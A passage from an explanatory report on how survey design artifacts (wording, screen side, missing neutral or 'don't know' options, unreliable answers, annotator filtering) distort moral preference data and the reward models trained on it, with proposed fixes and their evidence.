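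Correcting for the side an option appears on is easy because the midpoint between the two arrangements is neutral, but there is no neutral midpoint between wordings. In the disease problem, the certain programme gets an average of 47% across the two wordings. That figure applies only to an even mix of those two, and adding a third wording would change it. A split-ballot experiment measures how much answers depend on wording, but someone still has to decide which wording describes the decision fairly.

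Splitting the sample also reduces precision. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of a share near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference between two halves of the sample is 3.2. Measuring a wording effect with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 10,000 respondents, a number that a website with millions of visitors can reach much more easily than a laboratory study can.

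For trained models, the evidence covers only fixes for the effect of which side of the screen an option appears on. Adding a position term improved the ranking of chatbots in MT-Bench, but the judges there were language models. No one has tested whether it would also improve a reward model trained on people's moral choices.

### Should respondents be able to say "don't know"?

Many survey organisations leave out a "don't know" answer, largely because of *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002). The researchers analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the option attracted mostly people with little education and did not improve the quality of the remaining answers. They concluded that it may encourage satisficing, which here means skipping the mental work of reporting opinions people do have.

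Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. Half of the participants were offered a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip questions. Those without the option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Among those with it, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip, rising to 38.5% on the estate tax. Letting people skip questions is therefore a poor substitute for offering a "don't know" option.

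Offering a "don't know" option hardly changed the overall balance of opinion. Among those who took a side, support moved by an average of one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and by three points at most. The changes were larger among people who knew little about politics. This group was almost evenly split on the estate tax without the option, but with it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion favoured keeping the tax. This suggests that some people without an opinion had been guessing. But the expected shift did not appear on three of the eight questions.

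People who could say "don't know" were also more confident in the opinions they gave. Elkjær and Wlezien treat this as evidence against the satisficing theory, but the result is also consistent with that theory. If people with weak opinions chose "don't know" to avoid the effort of answering, the people who still gave opinions would be more confident on average.

A moral survey has to separate "I don't know" from "the car should ignore gender". The second answer states a policy, so Krosnick's objection applies to it less directly. Respondents have also chosen the two kinds of answer at different rates. When Beck and colleagues offered annotators a "don't know" option in 2022, fewer than 3% chose it and the distribution of labels did not change, according to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter. By contrast, 30% of answers in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues were to flip a coin, and nearly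 all of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of men and women. A survey can offer both kinds of answer to a random half of respondents to measure the effect of offering them.

Uncertain answers can also help a model's developers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a project in which annotators could mark a label as uncertain. The annotators did so more often for some genres of text, and the trained model struggled with the same genres.

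### Training a reward model on ties

Developers often collect more detailed answers than they use. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to rate, on a four-level scale, how much better the preferred reply was. The team then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded comparisons rated at the lower two.

Liu, Pan and colleagues instead give each comparison a number: 1 if the first reply is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie. They trained two small reward models on such labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that differs from the training data:

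| Labels | Accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On data like the training set, all eight versions scored between 93% and 94%. The labels came from a larger reward model, not from people. The model estimated the probability that one reply was better, and the researchers turned that probability into an answer on each scale.

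Finer labels help by reducing random error. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first reply. A two-level label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A three-level label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 can have the same average, 0.8, with a variance of 0.06. With unlimited data, both kinds of label would produce the same model.

The method assumes that changing the scale does not change the average answer, which can be badly wrong for moral questions. In Bigman and Gray's experiment, the average in favour of women was 0.88 with two answer options, but about 0.5 when a third, neutral option was added and scored as 0.5. The neutral option therefore changed what the model would learn, beyond reducing noise.

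Adding more ties did not steadily improve accuracy either. When Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and raised the share of ties from 0% to 75%, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 75% and 78% for Llama and between 82% and 85% for Gemma. When every comparison was a tie, both models did worse than chance.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that predicts ties directly. If *d* is the utility gap between A and B, and *θ* (at least 1) is the tendency to call a tie, then

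$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-d}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{d}}$$

and the remaining probability belongs to the tie. With a gap of 1 and a *θ* of 5, 35% of people prefer A, 7% prefer B and 58% call it a tie. If those 58% have to choose and do so at random, A gets 64% of the votes, and an ordinary model learns a gap of 0.58 instead of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive a correction that enlarges the learned gap to make up for this.

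The correction depends on people breaking ties at random, but Bigman and Gray's participants did not. It would widen their gap of 1.96 in favour of women, even though the gap should be close to zero. Liu, Ge and Zhu found that language models trained with ties did better than those trained in the ordinary way, but the ties came from other language models because datasets with human ties are scarce.

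Liu, Pan and colleagues think reward models don't need to predict ties. They argue that predicting a tie is useful in football, where a draw has consequences, but that a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences. That may be right for comparing two ways of planning a running routine, but in a decision about whom a car should spare, a tie can be the verdict people want the system to act on.

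### Asking again, and asking in another format

Repeating a question measures how reliable the answers are and adds one item per person. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint experiments about subjects such as immigrants, housing and political candidates. Each respondent saw five pairs and then the first pair again with its sides swapped. Between 73.0% and 80.7% made the same choice both times. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

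Practice doesn't seem to help. Jenke and King gave some respondents two warm-up questions before the pair they later repeated, and these people were no more consistent than the others.

Repeating a question also fails to detect any bias that affects both answers. In a survey of 1,037 people, Jenke and King primed some respondents to think about age before they chose between two candidates. This lowered the share who chose candidate A by 11 percentage points the first time they were asked, but it had no significant effect on how often people changed their answers. Only two of the eight differences in that experiment were statistically significant, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

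Asking for the same view in a different format can reveal biases from survey design, as the Moral Machine's sliders did for social status. A better version of this check would show a random half of users the sliders before the dilemmas, and would not set the sliders' starting positions from earlier answers. Asking about a general rule can also reveal that people want equal treatment, which their answers to single cases don't show.

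When two survey formats give different results, the more reliable one isn't necessarily more valid. Clayton and colleagues compared an experiment in which respondents chose between candidates with ordinary questions about party and policy, repeated after about a week. Respondents gave the same answer to the ordinary questions 87% to 97% of the time, but made the same choice between candidates only 79.5% of the time. The researchers still expect the ordinary questions to be less valid, because real choices involve trade-offs that those questions leave out.

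### Correcting an effect for unreliable answers

The share of people who repeat their answer can also correct an AMCE. Clayton and colleagues suppose that each person has a definite preference in every pair but reports the opposite with probability *τ*. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$R = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tau = \frac{1-\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

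These errors shrink the AMCE by a factor of 1 − 2*τ*, so dividing by that factor restores it:

$$\text{corrected AMCE} = \frac{\text{AMCE}}{1-2\tau} = \frac{\text{AMCE}}{\sqrt{2R-1}}$$

If 75% of people repeat their answer, *τ* is about 0.15 and the divisor is 0.71. The Moral Machine's gender effect of 0.12 would become 0.17, and its age effect of 0.49 would become 0.69. The 75% comes from political surveys, because the Moral Machine site did not deliberately repeat dilemmas. Clayton and colleagues offer a way to estimate this rate without repeated questions. They compare pairs of questions that differ in many attributes with pairs that differ in few, and extrapolate to a pair that differs in none. In all eight of their studies, the estimate was close to the rate they measured directly.

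The correction never changes the direction of an individual effect, but it can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the preference for sparing the young is 0.20 among women, 90% of whom give the same answer when asked again, and 0.18 among men, 70% of whom do. The corrected effects are 0.22 for women and 0.28 for men. In the eight replications, the correction reversed about 5% of such comparisons. Younger people and men often gave less reliable answers, and the Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young men.

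Clayton and colleagues found little sign that reliability depends on which options a pair contains, except in highly artificial cases. In kidney allocation, however, it does seem to depend on the pair. Over 99% of answers favoured the same patient in the easy pairs that Boerstler and colleagues tested, but no patient could get more than 85% if 15% of the answers to every pair were the opposite of what people preferred. A moral dataset that mixes easy and hard cases therefore needs a separate error rate for each.

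The formula also assumes that everyone has a preference. If half of respondents always chose A and the other half flipped a coin, A would get 75% of the votes, and 75% of people would repeat their answer. The corrected estimate would be that 85% prefer A and 15% prefer B, although nobody prefers B. The correction also enlarges artifacts along with values, so the Moral Machine's small effect for inaction would rise from 0.06 to 0.08, whatever its cause.

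This correction is well tested for political choices between two options, and simulations show that it usually reduces total error even after allowing for the uncertainty it adds. It has not been tested as a way to improve a trained model.

### Removing annotators and the risk to minorities

Developers often remove annotators who disagree with the rest, assuming they are careless. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators choose A and 20 choose B, and all of them answer sincerely. If a filter removes the 15 people furthest from the majority, 80 votes for A remain against 5 for B. The recorded majority rises from 80% to 94%, and the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores of A and B doubles from 1.39 to 2.77.

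*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that the usual agreement scores encourage removing annotators or labels that diverge from the rest, because that is the easiest way to raise the scores. It warns that a model trained on the resulting data can work worse for groups whose views have been averaged away.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual filters on two datasets. One has safety ratings of 350 items by 123 annotators, and the other has answers from 207 online workers to questions about their own experiences. Separate quality checks had already marked 15% of the first group and 19% of the second as spammers, so the researchers could see whether each filter removed spammers or other people.

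The filters often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. On the survey of workers, no filter identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety ratings, two of the three filters did slightly better, but only when they removed a small share of annotators. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators, so Fleisig and colleagues recommend staying below that level. They considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, so the threshold is a rough guide.

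Most spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, while many filters check for random clicking. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes a more promising method, which judges annotators by whether their own answers are consistent. This would protect people who consistently hold an unusual view, but it could also miss repetitive spammers, because someone who answers "no" to everything is consistent too. A survey could catch them by including reversed versions of a few questions, so that a person who approves of an action has to answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

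Ghafouri and colleagues' filter changed many verdicts in PluriHarms. But neither they nor Fleisig and colleagues trained a model on the filtered data, so it isn't clear whether filtering would improve the trained model.

The alternative is to train the model on the full split of answers. A model that learns "80% A, 20% B" retains information that a majority vote discards, and the RewardBench results for exact probabilities suggest that such labels can improve a reward model. Real projects, however, have to estimate the split from a few people. With five annotators per item, the standard error of an 80% share is 18 percentage points, so a good estimate needs many more annotators, which multiplies the cost of labelling. Training on the split also preserves any artifact in the answers. If a missing option has raised the share of people who choose to save women to 88%, a model that predicts the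 split perfectly will also predict 88%.

### Pretesting and documentation

Cognitive interviews, in which a few people answer a draft question and explain what they took it to mean, can find problems that no statistic reveals. The Moral Machine researchers could have asked people in several countries what each icon showed. Interviews for Bigman and Gray's survey could have revealed whether anyone read "treat equally" to mean that nobody would die. Researchers can then test the wordings that caused trouble in a split-ballot experiment, since a few interviews can't show how common a misunderstanding is.

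Many survey researchers spend weeks or months on such testing, but those who run surveys about AI often skip it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used the term inconsistently.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also recommend writing questions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read and putting any definitions in the question itself, because respondents often don't click on links to them. The Moral Machine, by contrast, kept its written descriptions behind a button. The evidence for these recommendations comes from survey research, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter knew of no studies that had tested them on labelled data.

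Documentation doesn't correct artifacts by itself, but the other fixes depend on it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter ask developers to publish the instructions, examples, test questions and wording, along with information about the annotators. American polling firms that joined a transparency scheme with similar rules have been more accurate than those that didn't, but this may be because careful firms are more willing to join. For moral datasets, the more direct benefit is that other researchers can look for artifacts. Ghafouri and colleagues list what those researchers would need: repeated items in different sessions, equivalent items in different wordings, random order, and data on the annotators with several questions about each concept.

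### Rebuilding a men-against-women dilemma

The fixes to data collection work best together. For example, a dilemma might involve a driverless car that will hit either a man or a woman. In the simplest version, the woman is always on the left, the question is "Whom should the car save?", and respondents must choose one.

The new version assigns 4,000 people at random to four groups. Half of them read "save" and the other half read "Whom should the car kill?" Within each half, one group has only the original two answers. The other can also choose "Stay on course, whoever is in the way". The computer randomly decides who appears on the left and who is in the car's path. After several other dilemmas, everyone sees this one again with the sides swapped. Here are some invented results:

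| Design | Result | What an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Woman always on the left, "save", two answers | 70% save the woman | A gap of 0.85, which mixes everything together |
| Random sides | 70% when she is on the left, 58% when she is on the right | A gap of 0.59 and a bonus of 0.26 for the left |
| Second wording, "kill" | 78% and 67% save her | A gap of 0.99, so the wording shifts it by 0.40 |
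| Third answer, "save" wording | 80% stay on course, 15% save the woman, 5% save the man | The share who want a rule that ignores gender |
| Repeat with sides swapped, "save" wording, two answers | 80% make the same choice | How reliable the answers are |

The neutral answer matters most here. With two answers and the "save" wording, 64% save the woman, averaged across the two sides. In the group that could also choose to stay on course, 80% did so and only 15% chose to save her. The other 49 points of the 64% must come from people who would have stayed on course, so about 61% of them save the woman when they have to choose. The figure a designer needs depends on whether the car can follow a neutral rule.

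The repeated item also helps explain the inconsistency. Suppose that, of the 20% who changed their choice, 16 points come from people who picked the left-hand picture both times and 4 from people who picked the right-hand one both times. The 12-point difference equals the effect of the side in the second row. Most of the switching in this example therefore comes from a habit of picking one side, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of weak moral views.

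With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Moral Machine could have collected many times this number of answers. The design can't show whether the people who chose the neutral rule did so out of principle or to avoid thinking. Adding a dilemma with an obvious answer would help, since someone who stays on course even when that kills five people instead of one may not be reading.

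### What later analysis cannot restore

If the survey had offered only two answers, analysts would know just one number, the 64%. Let *w* be the share who want to save the woman even when a neutral answer is available, *n* the share who would choose the neutral answer, and *x* the share of that neutral group who save her when pressed. Then

$$w + n\,x = 0.64$$

This equation has infinitely many solutions. For example, 64% might insist on saving the woman with nobody neutral, or 15% might insist on it with 80% neutral. More answers to the same question would make the 64% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

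Analysts can't use the existing data to recover the effect of a wording that nobody varied, or of a drawing that always accompanied the same character. They also can't recover the views of people who never visited the site, or judgments about groups that never appeared in a dilemma. Researchers can run a new split-ballot experiment and use it to adjust the old results, but they then have to assume that the new respondents resemble the old ones and that opinions haven't changed in between.

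In the table below, "simulated" means that a computer supplied the labels or the annotators.

| Artifact or error | Fix | Evidence from answers | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the screen | Randomise, record and model the side | Strong | None with human moral choices |
| Question order | Randomise and record the order | Strong for averages, weak for individuals | None |
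| Wording | Split-ballot experiment | Strong for measuring the effect, but no neutral wording to correct to | None |
| Hidden ties | Neutral answer for a random half | Strong for gender, dependent on wording for age | Gains with simulated labels |
| Non-attitudes | "Don't know" option | Mixed | Little |
| Unreliable answers | Repeated item and corrected AMCE | Strong for political choices, doubtful where difficulty varies | None |
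| Careless annotators | Remove fewer than 5% | Moderate, from two datasets | None |
| Disagreement lost in majority votes | Train on the split of answers | Keeps minority views, along with any artifacts | Gains with simulated labels |
| Misunderstood questions | Cognitive interviews | Standard practice in surveys | None |
| Crowded layout | One question per screen | Moderate | Small gain in one tweet experiment |
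| Unbalanced respondents | Weighting or copying labels | Good only if the weights capture the relevant traits | Gains with simulated annotators and in one study of real ratings |
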